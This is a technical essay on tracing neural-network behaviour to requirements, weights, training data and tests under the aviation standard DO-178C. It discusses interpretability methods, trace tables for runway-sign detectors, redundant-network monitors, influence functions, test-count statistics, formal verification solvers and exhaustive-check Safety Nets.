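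Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights to study how it chooses a gendered possessive pronoun and closes brackets. They also edited some of the resulting pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and they describe the effect as predictable. These edits are useful evidence that a behaviour can be traced to particular weights, since an edit based on a wrong trace would probably have failed.

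Circuit discovery examines only the part of the network behind one behaviour, but VPD's pieces have to account for the whole of each table. Researchers can measure the remainder that the pieces miss. Developers could in principle go through the pieces one by one and ask what each is for, which resembles the search for code without a requirement.

The trace would then lead to pieces rather than individual weights. A weight of 0.3 could be the sum of 0.5 from one piece and −0.2 from another, so it would have no single purpose. This may be acceptable, since engineers trace ordinary code by function rather than by character. But a label that describes when a piece is active isn't a requirement, so someone would still have to decide whether the product needs that piece.

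According to a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers decomposed only 28 million of the model's 67 million weights and left out the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. In the discussion, one of them said the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. A reader had worried that the circuits most important for safety might be of this kind. The researchers consider the approach more or less ready for larger models, but Kimi K2 has about 15,000 times as many weights as the model they decomposed.

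### Starting from a weight

All of these methods begin with a behaviour or with the whole network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead took one weight at a time and asked when it matters. Their procedure is automatic:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
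2. Ask a language model to write a short rule that describes those places, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`". Collect about 100 candidate rules.
3. Test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.
4. Keep the best rule and test it again on new text.

For step 3, they calculate

recovery = 1 − (*E*_rule − *E*_0) / (*E*_removed − *E*_0),

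where *E* is the model's prediction error: *E*_0 with the weight in place, *E*_removed without it, and *E*_rule with the weight restored only where the rule applies. Suppose the error is 2.00 with the weight and 2.10 without it. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the error down to 2.01, recovery is 90%. Restoring it everywhere else should then achieve almost nothing. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the opposite rule recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

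Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and an ordinary model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with about 70 million weights. They sampled non-zero weights from the layers of neurons.

| Model | Rule passed on the original text | Rule passed on new text | Rule passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
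| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the ordinary models, most of the apparent successes disappeared when the text changed. In the sparse models, the weights with the largest effects were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of them passed the strictest test. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine non-zero incoming weights, and the procedure found a separate rule for each, such as one for two-digit numbers.

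The percentages could rise with better tools. The rules can refer only to nearby words, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an unfinished string". The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models the researchers used, although the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

But even a perfect score would not complete the trace. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim emphasise that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. An evaluator would have to know both and then find a requirement that calls for that computation.

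### More than one explanation

Better tools may not lead to a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several possible interpretations of the same circuit, and more than one algorithm that matched a network's internal workings.

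For example, suppose the landing-gear network had two hidden units that both compute max(0, *a* + *g* − 1.5), and the horn sounds if their sum is positive. Either unit is enough to sound the horn, so there are two equally small circuits for the same requirement. Removing either unit alone doesn't change when the horn sounds, so both look unused, even though removing both silences it.

The interpretation can also be ambiguous. One engineer might describe a unit as detecting that both inputs are on, and another as detecting that at least two are on. These descriptions are equivalent with two inputs but would differ if someone later added a third.

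Redundancy alone need not rule out traceability, because developers can link two pieces of code to the same requirement. In the landing-gear example, they could link both units to LLR-12. But they would have to find every copy, and a search for the smallest circuit stops after finding one.

Explanations that disagree about untested inputs are a more serious problem, as Drori's pronoun circuits showed. One response that Méloux and colleagues point to is requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Removing parts adversarially, editing weights and predicting failures on new inputs can all rule out wrong explanations, but more than one explanation may still pass every test.

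### How hard is the search?

A network with just 60 nodes has about 10^18 possible subsets of nodes, and any of them could be the circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether an algorithm could find the circuit without searching through them all. They proved that many versions of the problem have no efficient algorithm, under standard assumptions in computer science. Many of these versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

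These results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that every real network is hard to analyse. The researchers also found easier versions of the problem that would still be useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a way to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

The circuit that a requirement is traced to has to be reasonably small to be informative, but it doesn't have to be the smallest possible, just as engineers don't have to write the shortest possible program. A developer could trace every requirement to all the weights without any search, because the complete network always produces its own behaviour, but an evaluator would learn nothing from this.

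### Tracing a failure

Engineers also use traces to find the code that caused a failure. Adelard considers it "often very difficult or meaningless" to attribute a failure to particular weights, because training data determine an AI component's behaviour, whereas engineers build requirements into ordinary software through design decisions that others can follow. Adelard also questions whether an AI component can contain a fault, and prefers to speak of errors, meaning behaviour that doesn't meet the intention of the design.

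"Meaningless" seems too strong for some small networks. In the faulty |x1 − x2| network, the error comes from the output weight of 0, and changing it to 1 fixes the network. Gao and colleagues likewise traced the failure on long lists to a circuit that averages over the text. Adelard's judgement is more convincing for a model with billions of weights, because many different changes to the weights might correct the same wrong answer, and no design document specifies which weight should have been different.

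Interpretability could still provide evidence about a narrower question. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model with bridges to a leading model, but only on a small set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusals. They think this could be a valuable tool for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An evaluator would have to check both the explanation of the sparse model and the accuracy of the bridges. So far, Gao and colleagues have tested the bridges only on a four-layer model.

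## Can a requirement be traced to data and tests instead?

People choose a neural network's training data, architecture, training settings and tests, and they can record why, even though nobody can say what each weight in a large network is for. For a small network with data collected for a single task, such records satisfy much of what DO-178C requires at its less strict levels. They don't show that the network does nothing beyond its requirements. For a language model trained on general text, most of the data can't be traced to any requirement.

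### What takes the place of low-level requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl looked for the counterpart of each DO-178C document in a project that trains a network. A low-level requirement must contain enough information to write the code. When a framework produces the network, the counterpart is the training data, the architecture and the "learning configuration", which consists of the loss function, the training settings, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions.

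| Ordinary software | Trained network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture, learning configuration |
| Source code | Inference architecture, weights |
| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test data |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None |

The empty cell is a loss because developers can then test only the function as a whole. Aravantinos and Diehl think it is unavoidable. If engineers could split "find the pedestrian" into small, precise steps, they could write the program by hand and wouldn't need a network.

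Tracing requirements directly to data can be pointless. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in an urban setting, every picture in the collection traces to "urban", so the trace doesn't justify any particular picture. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add an intermediate list of situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, which they call a domain coverage model. Each picture traces to a situation and each situation to the requirement. The list is too coarse if too many pictures trace to one situation, and too fine for the data if some situations have hardly any. Aravantinos and Diehl set no numerical thresholds for this, and they let engineers revise the list after seeing the data.

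The architecture and settings are harder to justify because engineers find them by trial and error. The only reason they can usually give for a version is that it did better than the one before. Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording this by linking each version to its predecessor and to both versions' scores on an agreed metric. They admit that a developer could cheat by handing over only the final version and claiming to have found it on the first attempt. Requiring developers to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time could prevent this, but some networks improve only after several layers are added.

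An ordinary trace has to make sense in the finished program, regardless of how the programmers developed it. A record of rising scores shows that the last network was the best one the team tried, but not why it works. The proposal also assumes a fixed collection of data, which is unrealistic for a self-driving car project that gathers more every day.

A safety conference rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, and they printed the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that tracing a requirement to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil that requirement. The objection seems right, so the trace has to continue from the data to test results.

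### A trace table for a runway-sign detector

Suppose a network has to find airport signs in pictures from an aircraft's camera and report whether each is red (an instruction) or yellow (information). Under the high-level requirements, SIGN-1 to SIGN-4, it must find at least 95% of signs in fair weather, rain, fog and snow respectively. The team tags every picture with its weather conditions. Each test picture contains one sign.

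| Requirement | Data attribute | Training images | Test images | Signs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-1 | Fair weather | 300 | 100 | 99 (99%) |
| SIGN-2 | Rain | 150 | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| SIGN-3 | Fog | 100 | 40 | 39 (97.5%) |
| SIGN-4 | Snow | 10 | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| None | Night | 40 | 0 | Not measured |

The detector found 193 of the 200 signs, or 96.5%, so it would have passed if the team had looked only at the average. The table shows that it fails in snow and that only 10 training images are snowy, which may be why.

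The 40 night images are the closest equivalent here to extraneous code. Either the team forgot to write a requirement or it collected images it doesn't need. Removing them is a bigger step than deleting a branch of code because the team has to retrain the network, which can change every weight, and then measure every result again.

A network can have an unintended function even when the table is complete. Suppose that all the foggy pictures, in both training and testing, show red signs. The network could learn to report "red" whenever there is fog. Every link in the table would be correct and every test of the colour in fog would pass, but the network would report "red" when the aircraft came to a yellow sign in fog. To catch this, the team would need separate rows for red and yellow signs in fog, so somebody would have to think of the combination first.

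In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) wrote data requirements covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. The number of combinations quickly outgrows the data. Their tool, DataTrace, reads the tags on the image files and links them to the requirements in both directions. Reviewers then check a sample of the links.

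The published matrix covers 552 images, with at least 48 for each attribute it counts. But the attributes can combine in 1,296 ways, so at least 744 combinations have no image. The weather counts (228 fair, 108 rain, 96 fog and 48 snow) add up to only 480, so at least 72 images don't trace to any of the four weather conditions. A trace table is meant to reveal such gaps, and someone would have to explain these 72 images.

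### The argument for level D

Dmitriev and colleagues concede that nobody can trace a network's weights to its functions. They argue that at level D nobody has to. Their workflow has five steps:

1. Train the network as part of designing the wider system, and freeze its weights.
2. Hand it to the software team as a design model. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, lets a model serve as low-level requirements.
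3. Treat the written requirements behind the network as both system requirements and high-level requirements.
4. Write the code from the network, which consists of simple arithmetic.
5. Test the program against the written requirements, in normal and abnormal conditions.

All the trouble is now in the low-level requirements, and DO-178C has no objectives for those at level D.

The weakest point in Dmitriev and colleagues' argument is probably that it depends on the authority agreeing that the weights are a design model rather than parameter data. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which NASA researchers wrote for the FAA, reconstructs the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. One of its premises for level D is that any file of parameter data is correct and complete. If the authority classed the weights as parameter data, developers would have to check this even at level D, and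 Dmitriev and colleagues consider that check impossible for a large network.

They tested the workflow on a runway-sign reader that only informs the pilot, who can still see the signs. They used a flight simulator to generate about 1,000 labelled pictures at four airports and kept 500, using 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. They added about 50 frames from real taxiing videos. To trace tests to requirements, they sorted the test images into folders, each named after the requirement its images covered. The network had to reach 95% precision, and it exceeded 99% on the real and synthetic test images combined.

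Of the eleven development and verification objectives for level D that the study lists, it leaves three out of scope because networks raise nothing new there: defining the software architecture, loading the program onto the target computer and checking that it works on that computer. It meets the others through tests and peer review. The evidence from the tests is weaker than the 99% suggests, for a few reasons:

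- What the study calls precision is the share of real signs that the network finds, usually known as recall. False detections don't lower it. A separate set of abnormal images does include pictures without signs.
- The team tested, corrected the data, retrained and tested again several times. Aravantinos and Diehl reserve the test data for a single final assessment, because repeated use lets the developers tune the network to them.
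- The team shuffled the simulated pictures before dividing them. A test picture may show the same sign as a training picture from a slightly different position.

The repeated testing did show that links to data can help explain failures. The team reviewed the signs that the network had missed and found, without interpreting any weights, that the most common causes were too few training images of certain conditions and badly placed labels.

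### Two networks for level C

At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply. The later runway-sign study followed a workflow proposed in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) and changed the system instead of explaining the network. This version is meant to warn the crew or brake the aircraft automatically, for example if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

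Two networks look for signs independently. One is a 19-layer YOLOv2 detector written in MATLAB, and the other is a Faster R-CNN detector in Python with a 50-layer core. Different people built them, using images from different flight simulators. A safety monitor compares their outputs and marks the result invalid if they disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs to meet only level D, while the system as a whole meets level C.

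They went through 23 objectives that level C adds. The table shows the nine that they did not meet directly.

| Objective | Difficulty | Treatment in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Identify derived low-level requirements and report them to the safety assessors | Nobody can tell which parts of a network have no parent requirement | Two networks and the monitor |
| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Nobody can link weights to functions | Two networks and the monitor |
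| Cover the low-level requirements with tests | No suitable measure exists for a network | Two networks and the monitor |
| Cover every program statement | Coverage of the program says little about the network | Two networks and the monitor |
| Show that the program complies with the low-level requirements and is robust; check the test procedures and results (four objectives) | None specific to networks | Tests of the networks, not of the program for the aircraft |
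| Cover the data and control links between program components | None specific to networks | Not carried out |

According to the study's text, the two-network design justifies five objectives, but the study's table supports this for only four. The fifth appears to be the one in the last row, where ordinary methods would work but the team left out source-code verification. The team also left out the camera, the preparation of its images, and the planning and quality-assurance objectives. According to the study, the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning has no counterpart to any of the first four objectives in the table.

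All four rows depend on the networks rarely making the same mistake. If each misread 1% of signs, and the mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one sign in 10,000. If the same patch of glare misled both, they could be wrong together on as many as one in 100. Separate data and designs should reduce shared errors, but Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the two outputs match, which doesn't show how often both are wrong in the same way.

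The monitor also allows the two networks' boxes to differ fairly widely in position. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts a result of 0.32 or more. Two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, score 0.33 and pass. The team chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to reach a particular level of safety.

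When the networks disagree, the monitor withholds the sign. The system is meant to stop an aircraft from entering a runway, so a withheld sign may itself be dangerous unless the crew know that the system has no reliable result.

### Does this serve the standard's purpose or only its wording?

This is hard to test against the reasoning behind DO-178C, because the standard states little of it. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, software is acceptable at level D if the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and the program satisfies them. They found that neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why the listed objectives are enough to show that either condition holds.

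At level D, the argument for networks seems consistent with the standard's purpose as well as its wording. The standard does not require developers to trace requirements into the internals of any program at this level, including one bought without its source code, and a failure would do only minor harm.

The level C result is less convincing. According to NASA's handbook, one reason for two-way traceability is to make sure that "only what is required is developed". In the runway-sign study, the trained network is the low-level requirement, so a program that reproduces it faithfully complies by definition, even if training produced a wrong weight. Only tests against the high-level requirement could reveal the fault.

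Some of the 14 objectives that the study counts as met directly also lose much of their meaning. For example, one objective is to confirm that low-level requirements conform to the project's standards, which the team did by peer-reviewing the networks. A reviewer can check the number of layers but can't interpret the weights.

The second network and the monitor serve the standard's purpose in a different way, since they are meant to limit the harm from an unintended function without anyone having to find it. That may be reasonable for a medium-criticality system, but it is not traceability, and an authority that accepts it should probably describe it as an alternative.

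Johann Schumann, who worked on all of these studies, also contributed to a more cautious NASA report, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (2024). In it, Agogino, Brat and colleagues treat the data as encoding the lower-level requirements. They write that, for functions like perception, developers cannot readily trace general requirements to such data, at least not in the way they trace requirements for ordinary software. They add that a network's performance scores do not readily relate to safety objectives either. A score of 99% on recognizing signs, for instance, doesn't measure how often an aircraft will enter a runway by mistake.

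### Tracing an output to training examples

The trace tables so far link batches of data to requirements. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples shaped a particular output. If a detector misread a sign in fog, the method might identify a dozen foggy pictures with the wrong label.

The oldest approach is the influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates what would happen without a given example, but avoids training the network again. If *L*(*x*) is the network's error on an input *x*, removing the training example *z* changes it by about

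(1/*n*) · ∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where *n* is the number of training examples. The symbol ∇ stands for how the error changes as each weight changes, and *H* describes how the slope of the average training error changes with the weights.

Take a model with one weight, *w*, that outputs *w* whatever the input. Training on the values 10, 12 and 20 with squared error sets *w* to their average, 14. Training without the 20 would give 11, a change of −3. The corresponding estimate of this change, (1/*n*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*), is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−12) = −2, which has the right sign but is a third too small. With a thousand examples instead of three, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

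Training a large network, however, usually stops before the error reaches a minimum, and a small change in the data can lead to quite different weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would also have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights. For the larger models, the passages that scored highest often shared a theme with the output rather than its exact words. These results don't show that removing those passages would have changed the output.

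The direct way to measure the reliability of influence functions is to remove groups of training examples, retrain the model and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. In 2022, Bae and colleagues found that influence functions are often poor predictors of how retraining changes a neural network, and that they come closer to describing a small adjustment to the finished network. In 2024, Zhe Li, Wei Zhao and colleagues tested influence functions on language models and found that they performed poorly in most settings.

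In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, a much more accurate method that calculates how a small change in the data would carry through every step of training. Its predictions came close to the results of actual retraining. However, the calculation for one output takes at least as much computation as training the model, and the experiments covered small models and fine-tuning rather than training a large language model from scratch. Nobody is going to retrain a model like Kimi K2 many times to check an attribution, so an evaluator would have little basis for trusting one.

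Even a perfect attribution would only connect examples to outputs, and a developer would still need to connect those examples to a requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl also considered tracing each weight to the examples that affected it most. They judged this possible but useless, since a reviewer who can't interpret a weight learns nothing from a list of pictures that affected it.

### When nobody gathered the data for a purpose

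The runway-sign trace begins when someone decides that the detector must work in snow and then collects snowy pictures. Developers of large language models mostly start from whatever text they can get. Kimi K2's developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Programs can tag documents by subject, much as DataTrace links images by weather, but there is no requirement for the model to have chess games or tax advice, or for how much of each. If a language model had a table like the sign detector's, most of the rows would have "None" in the first column.

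A developer could write a single requirement, such as "Predict the next token", and trace every document to it. The trace would be complete, but it wouldn't justify including any particular document. This is the same problem as with "urban", on a far larger scale.

A document can also serve more than one function. A page about a chemical accident may teach the model some chemistry, some history and the style of a news report. If an evaluator finds that the model can give dangerous advice about chemicals, that ability could come from thousands of harmless pages rather than one batch of documents. Deleting those pages could damage functions that people want.

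Data records are more useful for showing what developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues could trace the aim of excluding dangerous biology to a filter, the documents it removed and test scores near chance. But their filtered models could still use a dangerous passage supplied in the prompt, so even this trace supports a claim about what the models learned, not about everything they can do.

Developers have more control over fine-tuning, the later stage in which they train a model on examples of good answers. They can write those examples to follow a policy and trace each one to a rule, such as refusing to help with weapons. Aravantinos and Diehl say their method does not cover networks that start from earlier, general training, because that training has no connection to the final task. A language model acquires most of its abilities in that earlier training, including the ones that the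 fine-tuning examples teach it not to use.

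## Can testing or proof replace reading the weights?

If developers could establish directly what a network does, it would matter less that nobody can trace its weights. They can do this for a small network if somebody has written down the right answer for every input. For a language model, they can use tests to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use, but they cannot yet establish how it behaves on every input.

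### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the demands it receives. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, developers need enough tests that a system with failure rate *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

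The top of this fraction is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the bottom is about −*p*, so developers need about 3/*p* tests with no failures.

Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests, which is feasible for many systems. The runway-sign reader had 150 simulated test pictures. Even a perfect score on those would support only a claim that the miss rate is below 2%.

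For a system that runs continuously, failures are counted per hour rather than per demand. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand.

A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7/*p* tests, or 47,000 instead of the 30,000 needed when no failures are allowed. If developers retrain the network to fix the failure, they must restart the test count from zero. Adelard considers systems that keep learning in operation even harder to assure, because developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe.

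The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes, but they may all show the same few signs, and so count as far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

The tests must also represent the inputs that the system will receive in operation. Suppose the faulty |x1 − x2| network, which returns 0 whenever x2 is larger, is tested on inputs where x2 is larger only one time in a million. It would have a 97% chance of passing 30,000 random tests, and the claim of less than one failure in 10,000 would be true for those inputs. If a customer used it where x2 is larger half the time, it would fail on half of its inputs.

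Statistical testing can't replace the rule on unused code. It estimates an upper limit on how often a system fails under stated conditions, and a function that nobody asked for can stay within that limit if its trigger rarely occurs in those conditions, even though an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

### Bounds calculated from the training data

Developers would like to use the training data as evidence too, since they usually have much more of it than test data. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training examples, provided that both come from the same source. One of the simplest is

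true error ≤ training error + √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of training examples, *N* is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

*N* is too large for this bound to be useful. MobileNetV2, the image classifier from the framework measurements, has 4.3 million weights. If each takes up 16 bits, *N* is 2 to the power of 68.8 million. With a million training images, the square root is about 4.9, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 490 percentage points above the training error, which is always true because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

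The bound is this loose because it must hold for every possible setting of the weights, including those that memorise the training images and fail on everything else. Researchers can tighten it by showing that the network can be described in far fewer bits. If 100,000 bits were enough to describe MobileNetV2, the bound would fall to 19 percentage points, which is meaningful but still far too weak for a safety claim.

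A million fresh test images would give a much tighter bound. They would be used to test only one network, so *N* is 1, and with δ at 5% the same formula gives 0.12 percentage points. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), European aviation guidance calls for generalisation bounds but acknowledges that they are typically too loose for large networks.

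### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification covers every input in a region rather than a sample. Developers state a property, which is a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in it. A program called a solver then proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

Suppose the property is that the |x1 − x2| network never returns more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. A solver could proceed like this:

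1. Calculate the range of each hidden unit. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's value lies between 0 and 1. Their sum could then be as high as 2, which isn't enough to prove the property.
2. Split the problem according to whether the first unit is active. If it is, x1 is larger, so the second unit is zero and the output is at most 1.
3. If the first unit is inactive, only the second can contribute, and the output is again at most 1.
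4. No cases remain, so the property holds.

If training had produced 3 for the second output weight, the solver would instead find a counterexample such as (0, 1), for which the network returns 3. But the property would still hold if training had produced 0, because the network's output would never exceed 1, even when it wrongly returned 0. A proof rules out only the faults that would violate the stated property.

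Splitting on every unit would produce far too many cases in a larger network. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for neural networks. It extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. During the search, units can temporarily break the ReLU rule, which turns negative numbers into zero. Reluplex then repairs these units, and splits one into two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

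Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The 45 networks each have 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, scores five possible instructions, and chooses the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked is that a network must never choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

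An engineer can understand and check such a property without reading any weights. The property also covers a continuous range of situations, which no number of tests could do. But ten properties leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified, and proving them would not reveal an unwanted response that violates none of them.

### What current solvers can prove

Solvers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, which took from seconds to days to check a property and sometimes didn't finish. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property for ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property holds in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the networks violate the property in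 about a quarter of the combinations.

The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on ACAS Xu and four sets of image networks.

| Networks | Weights in each | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
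| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but the properties checked for it are much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Each property is that small changes to some or all of one photograph's 150,528 colour values cannot alter its classification. The 18 proofs therefore cover only 18 photographs and slight variations of each. They don't show that the network classifies any other photograph correctly, so they provide little evidence about how it would behave in use.

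The number of weights is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The solver settled every property for VGG16 but left 77 unsettled for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and bounds on those functions tend to be looser. The designers had even simplified these transformers to make them easier for solvers, using only two or three layers and replacing one of the standard operations. The transformers classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

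Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. This benchmark excluded most cases with known counterexamples, so false results could have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these cases came from one unfinished tool with a late bug, and α,β-CROWN had only one. An authority that accepted a proof instead of a trace would still have to trust the solver, which is a complicated program. An AI coding assistant wrote the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Ladner and colleagues want solvers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

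A proof may also fail to hold for the finished product because many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while the product rounds its calculations. An output very close to the limit set by a property could cross that limit in operation, even though the proof is mathematically correct.

The competition had no large language models, but *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to establish that GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, keeps the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method succeeded on 40% of 50 samples, using a safety factor of 2 to allow for errors in its approximations. Lowering the factor to 1.5 raised the success rate to 54%, but some of the guarantees were wrong. Attacks and random sampling helped justify the factor of 2, so these results seem weaker than the proofs for ACAS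 Xu.

They also have little practical meaning for someone typing text. A user can only change the input by whole tokens, and a neighbourhood of 0.002 around a token's internal numbers probably contains no other text.

### Proofs built from an explanation

The proof for the |x1 − x2| network needed only two cases because each hidden unit handles one order of the inputs. If researchers understood a larger network equally well, they might be able to shorten its proofs too. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this idea on small transformers that return the largest number in a list.

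Researchers have written programs that use a model's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. Without an explanation of how the model works, such a program has to run every input. For a model that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. But if the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program could examine just the 4,096 pairs of numbers and assume the worst case for anything the pairs don't determine.

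Those pessimistic assumptions usually make the guaranteed accuracy lower than the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this makes the method useful for judging explanations. A wrong or vague explanation leads to a weaker guarantee or a longer calculation than a faithful one. Drori's misleading circuits passed their tests partly because the test sentences left out certain cases, which a proof over all inputs would have covered.

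The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Real weights never match an explanation perfectly, and the small deviations follow no pattern that could shorten the calculation. The calculation has to cover the case where they all push the answer in the wrong direction at once, and these worst-case errors accumulate from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting arguments about typical errors instead, but the result would no longer be a strict proof.

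"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studied one-layer transformers without the neuron layers that hold many of a language model's weights. Even for these, the researchers could not shorten one part of the proof much. More importantly, compact proofs don't avoid the need to read the weights, because researchers have to understand a network before they can shorten its proof.

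### Checking every input

Developers can avoid both interpretation and solvers if the number of inputs is small enough to try them all. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried every input for simplified versions of two collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu. HCAS tells a pilot to turn, and VCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend.

Unlike most neural networks, these systems have a complete specification. Engineers had already calculated the best instruction for each situation on a grid and stored the results in a table. For the full ACAS X family, such tables are too large for aircraft. The raw version takes hundreds of gigabytes, and a heavily reduced one still needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore train networks to reproduce the table in less space, but the networks get some entries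 wrong.

A Safety Net corrects those errors:

1. Run the trained network on every grid point and compare its instruction with the one in the original table.
2. Wherever they differ, store the grid point and the correct instruction in a small correction table.
3. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point and look it up in the correction table.
4. If there is an entry, use it. Otherwise, use the network's answer.

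The combined system gives the same instruction as the original table at every grid point, whatever the weights are. A poor network only makes the correction table larger. Christensen and colleagues could therefore train and test on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but here there are no unseen grid points, and they want the network to memorise the table.

Among the networks tried, which had two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, those with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units usually worked best. The final systems use many small networks, one for each combination of values of certain inputs, such as the previous instruction.

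| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the original table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

In VCAS, 97.77% agreement still leaves more than 800,000 wrong answers. A statistical test might have led developers to accept or reject the whole network, whereas the exhaustive check identifies each wrong answer so that they can correct it.

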